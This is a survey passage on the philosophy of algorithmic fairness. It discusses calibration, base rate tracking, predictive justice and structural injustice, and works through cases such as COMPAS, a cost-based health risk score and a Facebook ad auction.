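*People are not coins*, by Eleonora Viganò and three colleagues, argues in its subtitle that morally distinct types of prediction call for different fairness constraints. Hertweck (2023), a summary by one of those colleagues, presents the paper as a reply to Hedden. The two cases do differ greatly, since a coin in Hedden's example carries its own chance on its label, whereas a defendant's score comes from what other people did. Grant calls one result evidentiary unfairness. Living in a poor neighbourhood predicts missed loan payments, so a poor applicant who would in fact repay has few ways of showing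 it. Nobody in Hedden's rooms is in that position. One of the fairness criteria Hedden rejects may therefore still be necessary for the kind of predictor that banks and courts use, even if none is necessary for every conceivable predictor.

### Base rates and the meaning of a score

Base rate tracking is an alternative to calibration that also applies to scores rather than decisions. The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed it in 2022, and it requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. In *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (2024), Eva splits this into two demands. The gap in average scores must be no larger than the gap in base rates, so that similar groups get similar treatment, and no smaller, so that different groups get different treatment.

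An invented example shows what the criterion adds. In each of two groups, 55 percent of the people who score 0.9 reoffend, as do 45 percent of those who score 0.2. The score is therefore equally good evidence about either group, as the weak form of calibration requires. But suppose 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second score 0.9, and everyone else scores 0.2. The groups' base rates are then 53 and 47 percent, while their average scores are 0.76 and 0.34. The tool satisfies weak calibration even though the gap between the groups is 42 percentage points in average scores and only 6 in actual reoffending.

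Full calibration would, because it makes each group's average score equal to its base rate. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, use this fact to show that full calibration implies base rate tracking. The reverse does not hold, since a tool can overestimate both groups by the same amount. They also ask whether the weaker criterion escapes the conflict with equal error rates. Let $\mu$ be a group's base rate, $f^+$ the average score of its members without the outcome, and $f^-$ the average distance below 1 of the scores of members with it. The group's average score is $(1-\mu)f^+ + \mu(1-f^-)$. It therefore exceeds the base rate by

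$$f^+ - \mu\,(f^+ + f^-).$$

Base rate tracking requires this quantity to be the same in both groups. If $f^+$ and $f^-$ are also the same, as the balance conditions require, then $\mu$ must be the same too, unless $f^+ + f^- = 0$ and the tool never errs. So the conflict remains, and Stewart and colleagues show that comparing ratios instead of differences does not remove it.

Eva's criterion allows mistakes in opposite directions to cancel out. He defends this with the example of an algorithm that scores four equal-sized groups of drivers by credit rating alone.

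| Drivers | Actual risk | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

A score of 5 percent is too harsh on old drivers compared with young ones, and a score of 10 percent is too lenient on them. In each age group, the average score is 7.5 percent and the actual risk is 3.75 percent. Eva judges the algorithm fair to young and old, although it is not calibrated. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, is unconvinced. The tool's leniency towards other old drivers does little for an old driver with good credit. And among the young, credit predicts nothing, yet a bad rating doubles the score. This second objection is hard to answer, because young drivers with bad credit get worse scores for no statistical reason.

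The half of Eva's criterion that requires treating different groups differently is also open to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that airports screen everyone's bags even though passengers differ in risk, and that many people consider this the fair way to screen.

Hu argues mainly against the belief that a calibrated score "means the same thing" for everyone. People belong to many groups at once. In her example, an algorithm has given everyone in the table below a score of 8. Each cell contains the same number of people and shows how likely they are to have the outcome.

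| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |
| Average | 92.5% | 67.5% |

The average for a score of 8 is 80 percent for Black people, for white people and at either age, so the algorithm is calibrated by race and by age. For Emily, who is white, female and 20, an 8 means 80 percent if she counts as a white person or as a 20-year-old, 67.5 percent if she counts as a woman, and 70 percent if she counts as all three. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem, and calibration by race does not solve it. Checking more groups helps, but only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group, because the people an imperfect predictor gets wrong also form a group. Hu adds that anyone who knew the right reference class for each person could look up the probability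 and would not need calibration.

Hu argues that calibration lacks the guarantee to individuals that made it look special, but she does not conclude that it is worthless. A judge would still learn something useful from knowing that an 8 means 92.5 percent for men and 67.5 percent for women. Her argument does not favour the system view either, since it applies just as well to statistics about a whole court. Equal detention rates for Black and white defendants could hide a large difference between young Black men and older ones.

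### Predictive justice

In *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), Seth Lazar and Jake Stone hold that models should meet a moral standard separate from the standards for decisions. In their view, a model is predictively just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate decline for advantaged ones. This position falls between the view that we should build just societies and forget about criteria for models, and the view that we should perfect the model and leave the rest to policymakers.

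Suppose a diagnostic model finds a disease in 90 percent of the advantaged patients who have it and 70 percent of the disadvantaged ones. If retraining would change those rates to 89 and 80 percent, the present model is unjust. If the only available change would give 60 and 71 percent, the present model may satisfy the principle despite the 20-point gap. In cases between these, people can reasonably disagree about what is disproportionate, so the principle gives a clear answer less often than a formula would.

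Lazar and Stone argue that the gap matters even before anyone acts on a prediction. The better-off tend to be the norm for the tools people use to represent the world, from sensors to censuses and medical research, and these tools tend to work better for them. That pattern results from background injustice and helps sustain it, so developers have a reason to counteract it. How bad a gap is depends partly on what caused it, how easily the developer could have avoided it, and how powerful the model's endorser is. Exam-monitoring software that works worse for darker skin, partly because lighter skin is the norm for cameras, is a worse case than a statistical accident. A gap is also worse when a state endorses the model than when a private individual does.

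This gives Lazar and Stone an answer to Hedden. They agree that the gap between his two rooms is not unjust, because it is an innocent artefact with no background injustice and nothing at stake. But they are less comfortable with that verdict if people play the game repeatedly for real benefits and burdens, and still less so if one room has a history of oppression. Hedden disagrees about the first change, because he thinks payoffs would not make the algorithm unfair to anyone on account of their room. Neither side can prove its intuition, but they are arguing about different kinds of standard. Hedden wants conditions that hold in every possible world, while Lazar and Stone want conditions that hold in unjust societies like those that exist.

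Lazar and Stone also have practical reasons for keeping the model's standard separate. An official's defence of a decision is circular if it relies on a prediction that the evaluator approved only because it leads to the right decisions. And engineers who adjust a model until it produces the society they favour may bypass the democratic process. But a model's performance depends partly on the cut-off, which is part of the decision. Lazar and Stone therefore propose testing models over a range of reasonable cut-offs and leaving the choice of cut-off to those with the authority to make it.

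Their theory suggests that the system argument confuses what a judgement is about with what makes it true. A door too narrow for wheelchairs has a fault, even though that fault depends on the size of wheelchairs and on who needs to get in. In the same way, a model can be unjust because of the society around it. A later paper, *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025), also considers how evidence is used. It proposes asking whether a piece of evidence would still be informative in a similar world without the relevant injustices. The output of a predictive policing algorithm fails this test and that of a camera-based system passes, and failure makes it more objectionable to use the evidence for punishment.

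### Is the question a category error?

Selbst and colleagues called it a category error to describe a tool as fair apart from its social context, meaning that fairness isn't a property a tool can have on its own. Narayanan argues for this at greater length. He says the question of whether an algorithm is fair can be understood in two ways. If it is about the statistical properties of one component, it has little bearing on harm or justice. If it is about the whole decision system, nobody can answer it by studying the algorithm.

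In his best example, Narayanan asks whether using COMPAS would be just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in it. Detaining people because of a prediction means jailing them for crimes they have not committed, which arguably fails to respect them as responsible agents. Defendants may be unable to understand or challenge their scores. Neighbourhoods that already have many people in jail bear the side effects, and the tool may delay deeper reform. Narayanan argues that a debate about disparities leaves out these objections, though he does not insist that they succeed.

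Narayanan finds a similar case in hiring software. Applicants for retail and call-centre jobs have to perform in automated video interviews or pop virtual balloons in a game, often with no good evidence that the results predict how well anyone will work. He thinks this demeans them even if the scores show no disparity by race or sex. Employers rarely put software engineers through the same thing, so the harm falls mostly on people with lower incomes, a pattern that a fairness statistic calculated within one employer's system cannot show.

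These examples show that equal statistics are not enough for justice, and the Kentucky study shows that the scores do not determine who benefits. Neither result makes the fairness of a model meaningless, because a model can be fair even when using it is the wrong choice.

Some of Narayanan's own evidence suggests that an algorithm can itself be unfair. Journalists found that a video-interview tool gave much higher scores to the same recording when they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. They did not need to study any employer to find that fault. Narayanan also concedes that the problem was a discriminatory algorithm in a small number of cases. His examples that more or less fit this description include a résumé screener that Amazon abandoned because of gender bias. Such cases could not exist if calling an algorithm unfair were a category error.

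A defender of the strong claim could reply that "the screener was unfair" is short for "any likely use of it would have been unfair to women." That may well be right, but then the sentence is meaningful and often true. It just needs a reference to a use, as "too narrow" needs a reference to wheelchairs.

The system argument does support a weaker claim, which Narayanan also makes. In a textbook, he and his colleagues described fairness metrics as "at best diagnostics" that may reveal discrimination in the wider system, and said that nobody should impose them as constraints. Similarly, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman treats a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as a sign of unfairness but not unfairness itself, because the ratio also depends on base rates.

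On this view, which statistic deserves attention depends on the institution. In the court that detains people, the false positive rate is the share of harmless people it would jail, so a threefold gap between groups needs explaining. The explanation may be innocent, as it is in Hedden's rooms. In the court that offers help, the false negative rate is more informative. Equal rates don't show that a court is fair in other respects, and imposing them can do harm, as equalized odds did to group B in the earlier example.

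Hedden could accept nearly all of this. He compares a predictive algorithm to a congestion charge that burdens poor drivers most. A city that cares about both traffic and inequality can keep the charge to reduce traffic and cut taxes for low earners to reduce inequality. Likewise, a government can leave a fair algorithm alone and change the cut-offs, the consequences or the surrounding society. Where none of that is feasible, he thinks there is sometimes good reason to modify or abandon an algorithm that is fair in itself. So he and Narayanan might give a county the same advice while disagreeing about whether to call the algorithm unfair.

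### Algorithmic bureaucracies

Narayanan wants researchers to study the "algorithmic bureaucracy" instead. He takes the term from earlier work and uses "bureaucracy" neutrally, for any hierarchical organisation, public or private, in which senior officials make policies and "street-level" staff such as caseworkers apply them. He thinks nearly every part of a picture common among engineers is wrong, in which officials state a goal, machine learning finds the best policy for it and software applies the policy to each case.

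Officials seldom have a stated goal they can give to a model's developers. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that administrators discover how much they value one thing against another by choosing between concrete policies. A predictive model needs its objective in advance, so someone has to choose one, and that may be an engineer who picks a convenient target variable. In the allocation of donated organs, Narayanan says, the move to algorithms has favoured maximising benefit over other considerations, such as what a patient deserves, without much public debate. He wants institutions to work out their goals while they build and test models, and to state them publicly. He thinks democratic politics should determine how much disparity an institution ought to correct.

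Fairness researchers have mostly ignored the cost of policies. A welfare office could spend money on a better model for finding the neediest families, or use a cruder model and help more families. Juan Carlos Perdomo shows that under certain conditions, using the cruder model and helping more families does more good. Predicting who is at risk also differs from predicting who would benefit from help. One student may be likely to drop out because she is failing, and another because he plans to start a company, but tutoring will help only the first.

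The people who apply a policy to individual cases also know things that are not in the model. When judges override risk scores, they often do so for a moral reason that the designers left out, such as the lower culpability of young defendants. In one study that Narayanan cites, a tenth of judges predicted better than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they had information that it lacked. This is a reason to preserve discretion for some judges, but it gives little reason to preserve it for the other nine-tenths.

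None of this research depends on the category-error claim, and some of it relies on facts about the model. Stevenson and Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of various crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short time in jail is a grave harm, so detention is justified only for someone who poses an extremely high risk of serious crime. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify such people. If they are right, a county should not detain anyone based on a COMPAS score, even if its errors fall equally on every group. The survey measures how much people value liberty, but the conclusion also depends on how well the tools predict crime.

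## Biased decisions and unjust social structures

Studying a whole bureaucracy, as Narayanan recommends, can still miss an injustice that no office in it commits. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young analysed such cases in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003). She used the term "structural injustice" for unjust disadvantage that many ordinary practices produce together, whether or not any one decision-maker is biased. Where structural injustice is widespread, an algorithm may assess every applicant accurately and evenly while many of them still lack what justice requires.

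### Why Sandy has nowhere to live

Young uses the example of Sandy, a fictional white single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. A developer buys her building to convert it into condominiums. She already spends more than three hours a day on buses, so she looks for an apartment near the mall, but there are few and she can't afford them. An agent goes out of his way to help her. The wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. She settles for a one-bedroom apartment forty-five minutes' drive from work and spends her savings on a down payment for a car. Then she learns that the landlord, like most landlords, wants a deposit of three months' rent. She doesn't have it, so she may become homeless.

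Nobody in the story breaks the law or mistreats Sandy. Young denies that Sandy is to blame, since Sandy works steadily and follows the rules. Her situation isn't just bad luck either, because a shortage of decent cheap housing is predictable in a city that leaves housing to the market. Affluent professionals who want to live in the centre give investors a reason to convert old buildings, though none of them intends to displace anyone. Planners' decisions decades ago about where to put highways and rail lines also matter.

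Young assumes that Sandy's situation is unjust and doesn't try to convince readers who think nobody is owed an apartment. The Blog of the APA's *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (2025) gives a further reason to agree with her: in an affluent society, other people benefit from the practices that put Sandy in this position.

Courts and everyday morality usually assign responsibility by finding the person whose voluntary act caused a harm. That person deserves blame or owes compensation, and no one else is held responsible. Young calls this the liability model and thinks it doesn't work for Sandy, because nobody can trace her eviction to any particular home buyer or planner. She proposes that people who take part in the processes share a "political responsibility" to change them, even if they have done nothing blameworthy. This responsibility concerns the future more than the past, leaves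 people some choice about what to do, and requires them to act together, often through government. Sandy shares it too, and Young thinks people in her position should often take the lead, because they have the most at stake and can see how a proposed reform would work in practice.

How much a person should do depends on their connection to the injustice, their power, their privilege and their interest in change. A zoning official has the power to alter the housing supply. An affluent renter has little power but can adapt to reforms without serious hardship, which Young considers a reason for the renter to support them.

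Young thinks that banks that refuse to lend in certain neighbourhoods, a practice called redlining, deserve punishment, and so do landlords who let their buildings decay. But she argues that a city could punish all of them and still be short of housing. Critics may object that her account does not identify who wronged whom, which leaves Sandy with no one to sue. This objection defeats the account only if every injustice needs a wrongdoer, and Sandy's case is a good reason to doubt that.

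A more practical worry is that people will neglect a responsibility if nobody can blame them for neglecting it. A paper on the programme of AAP (2026), an Australasian philosophy conference, proposes instead that citizens and institutions have "duties of superintendence" to monitor, evaluate and manage social systems. Under this proposal, tenants could blame a housing agency that never checked how its algorithm affected them, because the agency would have neglected a definite duty.

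### A fair loan in an unaffordable city

Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, adapts Young's story to algorithms. Mandy, a low-paid single mother, lives in a city where a technology company's well-paid employees have driven up house prices. Her landlord evicts her to renovate and raise the rent. She applies for a bank loan, and the company is involved in the algorithm that allocates it. Under public pressure, the company has made the algorithm satisfy equality of opportunity, a weaker version of equalized odds that requires only equal true positive rates. Mandy gets the maximum loan, and the company announces that it has "operationalized social justice." But she still can't afford the rents, and she will probably go further into debt.

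Kasirzadeh argues that most fairness metrics concern how things such as loans or correct predictions are distributed among groups. They don't account for the processes that made Mandy need a loan. A fair distribution therefore has little moral significance until someone compares it with the sources of the injustice.

The story refutes the company's announcement, but it does not show that the metric is worthless, because the city would be worse if rents were the same and the lender also turned away creditworthy women. Kasirzadeh accepts this and treats distributive and structural justice as complements. Mandy's case also differs from Sandy's in who can be held responsible. Kasirzadeh identifies the company's activities as the key cause of the injustice, so Mandy, unlike Sandy, can demand that a particular powerful institution change.

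Auditors may also use "structural injustice" in a different sense. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, start from an ideal distribution among individuals and observe that every real system deviates from it. They call it structural injustice when the deviations fall unfairly on some groups. Suppose everyone who would repay a loan ought to get one, and a bank wrongly refuses 10 percent of these people in one group and 30 percent in another. A group metric can detect that difference. They acknowledge that this is not Young's sense of the term, and they warn against treating a satisfied metric as proof of justice. Mandy's lender might have no structural injustice in their sense even if there was a lot of it, in Young's sense, in her city.

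### Judging an algorithm by its effect on racial inequality

Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, turn the structural view into a test for racial discrimination in the United States. In their view, using an algorithm is racially discriminatory if it harms marginalised people in ways that add to racial stratification, regardless of what the designers intended or whether the error rates are equal.

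An algorithm can be perfectly accurate and still contribute to injustice. Suppose a company promotes Black employees less often because its managers are prejudiced, and it trains a hiring algorithm to predict promotion. If the managers don't change, a perfectly accurate algorithm will rank Black applicants lower. Car insurance can have a similar effect without prejudiced managers. Poor people file more claims because they can't absorb small losses, and insurers consider it fair to base premiums on expected claims. Since Black Americans are poorer on average, accurate premiums can worsen an existing inequality.

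The test can also favour different cut-offs for different races, as the legal scholar Aziz Huq has proposed for criminal justice. Huq argues that jailing a Black person does more damage to the surrounding community, because of the way American policing and punishment already burden Black neighbourhoods. Some invented numbers show how this changes the threshold. If preventing a crime is worth 100 units, and detention costs the defendant 40 and the community 10, detention does more good than harm when the risk exceeds 50 percent. If the cost to the community is 30, the risk has to exceed 70 percent. (A full calculation would also count where the victims of crime live, which might push the threshold back down.)

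Deborah Hellman objects that a benefit to some members of a group cannot make up for unfairness to others. If COMPAS treats Black defendants unfairly, helping Black people it never scored does not remedy that. Kassam and Marino answer that fairness may not be the central value in opposing racism. This reply concedes a lot, because under the thresholds above, a white defendant with a 60 percent risk is jailed while a Black defendant with the same risk is released. The white defendant can object to being treated worse than someone with the same risk, and nothing in the test addresses that objection. Kassam and Marino have described a serious way an algorithm can do harm, but avoiding that harm can conflict with fairness to individuals.

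### Formal and substantive equality

Hellman's objection and the reply rest on different ideas of equality. Formal equality means treating people alike when they are alike in the relevant respects at the time of the decision. Substantive equality means removing social hierarchies, in which dominant groups treat others as inferior and control more of the resources. It does not require everyone to have the same talents. A college that admits applicants strictly by grades and test scores satisfies formal equality. But if Black children go to worse-funded schools, the policy carries that disadvantage forward, so a supporter of substantive equality will object.

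In these terms, Green objects that research examining a single decision adopts the formal idea. Researchers who do this can respond to the conflict between statistical criteria by choosing one criterion, usually a form of calibration or predictive parity, or by measuring the trade-offs and striking a balance. Either way, they take for granted how many people in each group are high-risk and what the court does to those people.

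Green uses a perfectly accurate tool to show what this leaves out. In the earlier example, groups A and B have 1,000 defendants each, and 500 in A and 250 in B would reoffend. A perfect tool flags exactly those people, so it satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity. But if the court jails everyone flagged, it jails half of group A and a quarter of group B. If discrimination caused the higher rate of offending in A, jailing these people adds to the harm that discrimination already did. One could reply that these 500 people would commit crimes and that their victims matter too. Green answers that a court can respond to risk without jailing people, so how far he is right depends on how well the alternatives work.

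Green recommends two kinds of reform. The "relational response" reduces the disparities that feed into the decision. For pretrial justice, he cites research showing that education, welfare and affordable housing reduce crime, and he would decriminalise conduct that legislators made criminal to subjugate minorities. The "structural response" reduces the harm done to people whom the court judges unfavourably. Several jurisdictions have stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies, with no observed increase in reoffending. Other programmes support high-risk defendants instead of detaining them, and Green cites evidence that some of these reduce reoffending.

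### Does the mathematical conflict disappear?

Green's title refers to escaping the impossibility of fairness. Whether reform achieves this depends on the kind of reform. Suppose, as in the original example, that 60 percent of flags are correct in both groups and the tool catches 60 percent of reoffenders in each. A group's false positive rate is then $0.4 \times p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is its base rate. If social reforms gradually lower group A's base rate while B's stays at 25 percent, the gap between their false positive rates closes as follows.

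| Base rate in group A | False positive rate in A | False positive rate in B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40.0% | 13.3% | 3.0 |
| 40% | 26.7% | 13.3% | 2.0 |
| 30% | 17.1% | 13.3% | 1.3 |
| 25% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 1.0 |

The conflict disappears only in the last row, but the partial reforms shrink it.

Reducing the harm of a flag does not change the false positive rates. If the court cuts detention from thirty days to three, people who would not have reoffended lose on average 1.2 days in group A and 0.4 in group B, instead of twelve and four. The difference between the groups falls from eight days to 0.8. But the false positive rates are still 40 and 13.3 percent, and no choice of cut-offs will reconcile the criteria, so the conflict remains even though it matters less. Green partly acknowledges this when he writes that without the surrounding harms the conflict would not arise or would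 at least be less concerning.

Green's diagnosis that a narrow frame of analysis produces the dilemma needs the same qualification. The arithmetic is the same however much a judge knows about society, but the narrow frame hides other things a county could do. Some of these take decades, and the court needs a cut-off in the meantime. Green considers the usual statistical methods appropriate when a decision involves no social hierarchy and does not make one worse. For a court whose decisions fail both conditions, he calls those methods insufficient but says little about which cut-off to use until the slower changes take effect.

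One might also object that engineers cannot be expected to reform society. A programmer at a company that sells risk scores cannot build affordable housing, and Green does not expect her to. He wants communities, social movements and policymakers to lead, with algorithms in a supporting role, such as helping states clear old criminal records. He asks computer scientists to stop calling a tool fair based on mathematical tests alone, and sometimes to decline to build one. Kasirzadeh adds that a computer scientist is also a citizen, with a responsibility to work against structural injustice within her capacity. Young had responded to a more general form of this objection, that her view makes nearly everyone responsible for nearly everything, by advising people to concentrate on injustices they have more capacity to influence.

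These replies make the demand on individual engineers quite modest. A harder problem is that Green wants anyone who claims an algorithm promotes fairness to have a theory of how society should change. Engineers have no special knowledge of that, and voters disagree about it. Green admits that his questions have no neutral answers, which is a good reason not to let a vendor answer them alone.

### Copying one feature of a just world

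Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, trace the problem to ideal theory, a method in political philosophy. An ideal theorist describes a perfectly just society and judges the actual one by how far it is from that description. A non-ideal theorist starts with an injustice that people complain about, looks for its causes, and asks who should address them. Fazelpour and Lipton regard most work on fair machine learning as small-scale ideal theory. Researchers pick a feature that a just world might have, such as equal admission rates for men and women, and adjust the model until its predictions have that feature.

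The result may be a world that resembles the ideal in one respect but gets worse in others. Lipton and two colleagues had found an example in data on computer science graduate admissions. A method that equalised admission rates without using an applicant's sex did so by favouring subfields that attract more women, such as human-computer interaction. The following invented numbers, for 50 women and 50 men, illustrate the possible effects.

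| Applicants | Number | Admitted before | Admitted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in human-computer interaction | 40 | 8 | 12 |
| Men in human-computer interaction | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Women in machine learning | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Men in machine learning | 40 | 16 | 12 |
| All women | 50 | 12 | 15 |
| All men | 50 | 18 | 15 |

The programme now admits 30 percent of each sex. But it has rejected a woman from machine learning, the field that most lacked women, and given a place to a man in the other field. Future applicants also have a reason to stay in the fields where their sex is already common.

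The same disparity can have different causes and call for different responses. In American higher education, white students are underrepresented relative to Asian students, and Black students are underrepresented relative to white students. Both gaps violate demographic parity, and a metric that ignores which group is which treats them the same. But Fazelpour and Lipton point out that the first gap arose despite historical discrimination against Asian Americans, while the second stems from discrimination against Black Americans.

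Parity metrics also cannot identify who is responsible for a disparity. If sex affects schooling and schooling affects hiring, the school, the employer or both may have caused a disparity in hiring. So the critics' objection that Young cannot say who wronged whom applies to parity metrics as well. Fazelpour and Lipton also propose a different reading of the impossibility results, which is that an employer or a court cannot end every disparity by changing only its own predictions, the one thing it controls.

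This approach still uses ideals. Following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, Fazelpour and Lipton treat them as hypotheses about what would solve a problem, which people can revise if the solution fails. In *When the Ideal Does Not Compute*, Sahlgren goes further in reconciling the two methods. He describes six non-ideal ways of working on fair machine learning and argues that they complement the standard one because they answer different questions. The admissions example supports him. Equal rates were a poor guide to action there, but judging the result to be a step backwards still required some idea of what fair opportunities for women in computing would look like.

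### What a racial or sex group is

Formal equality depends on separating a person's group from the other ways people are alike or different. Many researchers do this with causal models, which represent each characteristic as a point and draw arrows from causes to effects. Their standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where the university accepted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female ones. Within departments the gap vanished or slightly reversed. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments with fewer places per applicant. The computer scientist Judea Pearl draws one arrow directly from sex to admission and another path that runs through choice of department. He identifies discrimination with the direct arrow, which a researcher measures by holding the department constant and changing only the applicant's sex.

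Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this calculation rests on a mistake about what sex is as a social category. It assumes modularity, meaning that one can change any causal link without changing the others. But in a society that regards mathematics as a male subject, that belief and the choices that go with it are part of what it means to be a man or a woman, so choosing certain subjects is not simply an effect of a bodily trait.

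They use religion as a comparison. An individual Catholic may reject the pope's infallibility, but the pope's position is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. It is therefore unclear what someone would measure by trying to isolate the effect of being Catholic from the effects of all Catholic beliefs and practices.

They also imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes. This is irrational and unkind, but it is not wrong in the way that sex discrimination is, because earlobes don't affect how people are treated elsewhere in society. If schools and families steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would be much more serious. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that sex discrimination gets its special moral character from the practices that Pearl's diagram treats as separate effects of sex.

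Some apparently neutral features used by an algorithm may therefore partly make up the group. A data set might have one column for race and others for postcode, income and family history. An analyst who compares Black and white applicants only when their other entries match may have removed much of what being Black involves in that society. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not say that every decision based on such features is wrong, since judging that requires a moral theory as well as an account of the group.

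The philosopher Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, defends causal tests of discrimination by arguing that many experiments alter a signal of race rather than race itself. For example, a researcher might send employers identical résumés under names that suggest different races and count the replies. This works even if race is a social construction, because the researcher needs to change only what the employer sees. Weinberger concedes that causal analysis alone can't settle what counts as a signal of race, which also depends on sociology and on moral views about discrimination.

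His reply works when the question is whether a particular decision-maker responds to race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could accept the résumé experiment, since they grant that one can change a single feature of an individual and watch how people react. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, a later paper on such studies, also accepts that empirical tests of discrimination are possible, provided that researchers defend their assumptions about what race is and what treatment is fair. But the experiment cannot settle questions like the one in the Berkeley case. Even if admissions officers ignored sex, women could still fare worse because the university had given fewer places to the departments they chose, and someone would have to judge whether that allocation was fair.

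## How algorithms cause or worsen injustice

The causal models in the Berkeley dispute were meant to isolate the effect of a person's sex on a decision. Someone who blames an algorithm for an injustice makes a different causal claim, about what would have happened without the algorithm. The claim depends on what the algorithm is compared with, which might be earlier decisions by human staff, a different algorithm or no selection at all.

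Suppose two groups equally need a clinic's extra help, and staff give it to 20 percent of each. If the clinic starts using an algorithm to score patients and the shares become 20 and 10 percent, the algorithm creates a disparity. If the shares were already 20 and 10 percent, an algorithm that leaves them unchanged passes on the existing disparity, and one that changes them to 20 and 5 percent enlarges it. An algorithm can also do harm without changing the shares. It can make a refusal harder to contest, because the patient can't find out what counted against her, or make it look legitimate, because the clinic can answer that a computer ranked everyone by the same formula.

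An algorithm that passes on an existing disparity can turn a disadvantage in one area into a disadvantage in another, as happened with an American health score. Passing on a disparity may therefore be more serious than it seems, even if it looks like the least serious of these because the disparity already existed.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so they use risk scores to choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used score at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. Unusually for outside researchers, they had the algorithm's inputs, scores and target variable, as well as the patients' medical records.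 The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The algorithm did not use race, yet at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. This happened because the target variable was the patient's medical costs in the following year. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, so an accurate prediction of costs understated how sick they were relative to white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues cite research suggesting that their costs were lower because poverty makes it harder to get to a doctor even with insurance, and because many Black patients have less trust in the health system or receive different treatment from it.

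The usual audits could easily have missed this. The score was close to calibrated for cost, since at the median score Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. A check of demographic parity might even have suggested that the programme favoured Black patients, who made up about 12 percent of the sample but 17.7 percent of the patients the hospital identified automatically. That share was too low only relative to how ill Black patients were.

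To measure the shortfall, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This best-known result of the study relies on patients' recorded illnesses, which a real model would have to predict. The researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each was trained to predict, and these results better indicate what an institution could achieve.

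| Target variable | Black share of the highest-risk 3% | Share of all costs in that 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in that 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected patients also accounted for more of the illness but less of the spending.

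The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 percent. Much of the harm therefore came from the choice of target, but changing the target did nothing about the barriers that kept spending on Black patients low.

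The comparison here is between one target and another. The study had no hospital without a score, so it can't tell us whether Black patients would have received more places if doctors had chosen alone. (Doctors who did see the scores corrected only a small part of the bias.)

### An auction for women's attention

An algorithm with a reasonable target can also produce a disparity that the people it reaches did nothing to cause. In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) tested a Facebook ad offering information about careers in science and technology. The advertiser asked Facebook to show the ad to men and women over 18 in 191 countries, but it reached over 20 percent more men than women. Among people aged 25 to 34, men saw it about 663,000 times and women about 496,000 times.

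Women who saw the advertisement clicked on it more often than men did, 0.167 percent of the time compared with 0.131 percent, which suggests that the algorithm had not learned that women were less interested. Women were also more active than men on Facebook, so the algorithm had no shortage of women to show the advertisement to.

Lambrecht and Tucker also considered whether the algorithm had absorbed local sexism. They compared countries by women's employment, girls' schooling and an index of equality between the sexes, and found that none of these explained how many fewer women than men the advertisement reached. This test is weaker than the others because the equality index covered only 42 countries and the analysis treated every country without data as if it scored below the median. Two measures did matter when they counted how often the advertisement appeared instead of how many people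 saw it. The gap was larger where more women had jobs and smaller where more girls went to secondary school, which is not the pattern one would expect from sexism alone.

They think the most likely explanation is price. Advertisers compete in an automatic auction each time someone loads a page. Suppose the careers site bids 20 cents to reach anyone, while a shop bids 15 cents to reach a man and 25 cents to reach a woman. The careers site then reaches only men, though neither bidder wants to keep women out of science. Facebook's suggested bids were about 5 cents higher for women on average, with the largest differences between ages 25 and 44. In data from one online retailer, women who clicked on its advertisements were more likely than men to put something in their shopping cart, which may explain the higher bids.

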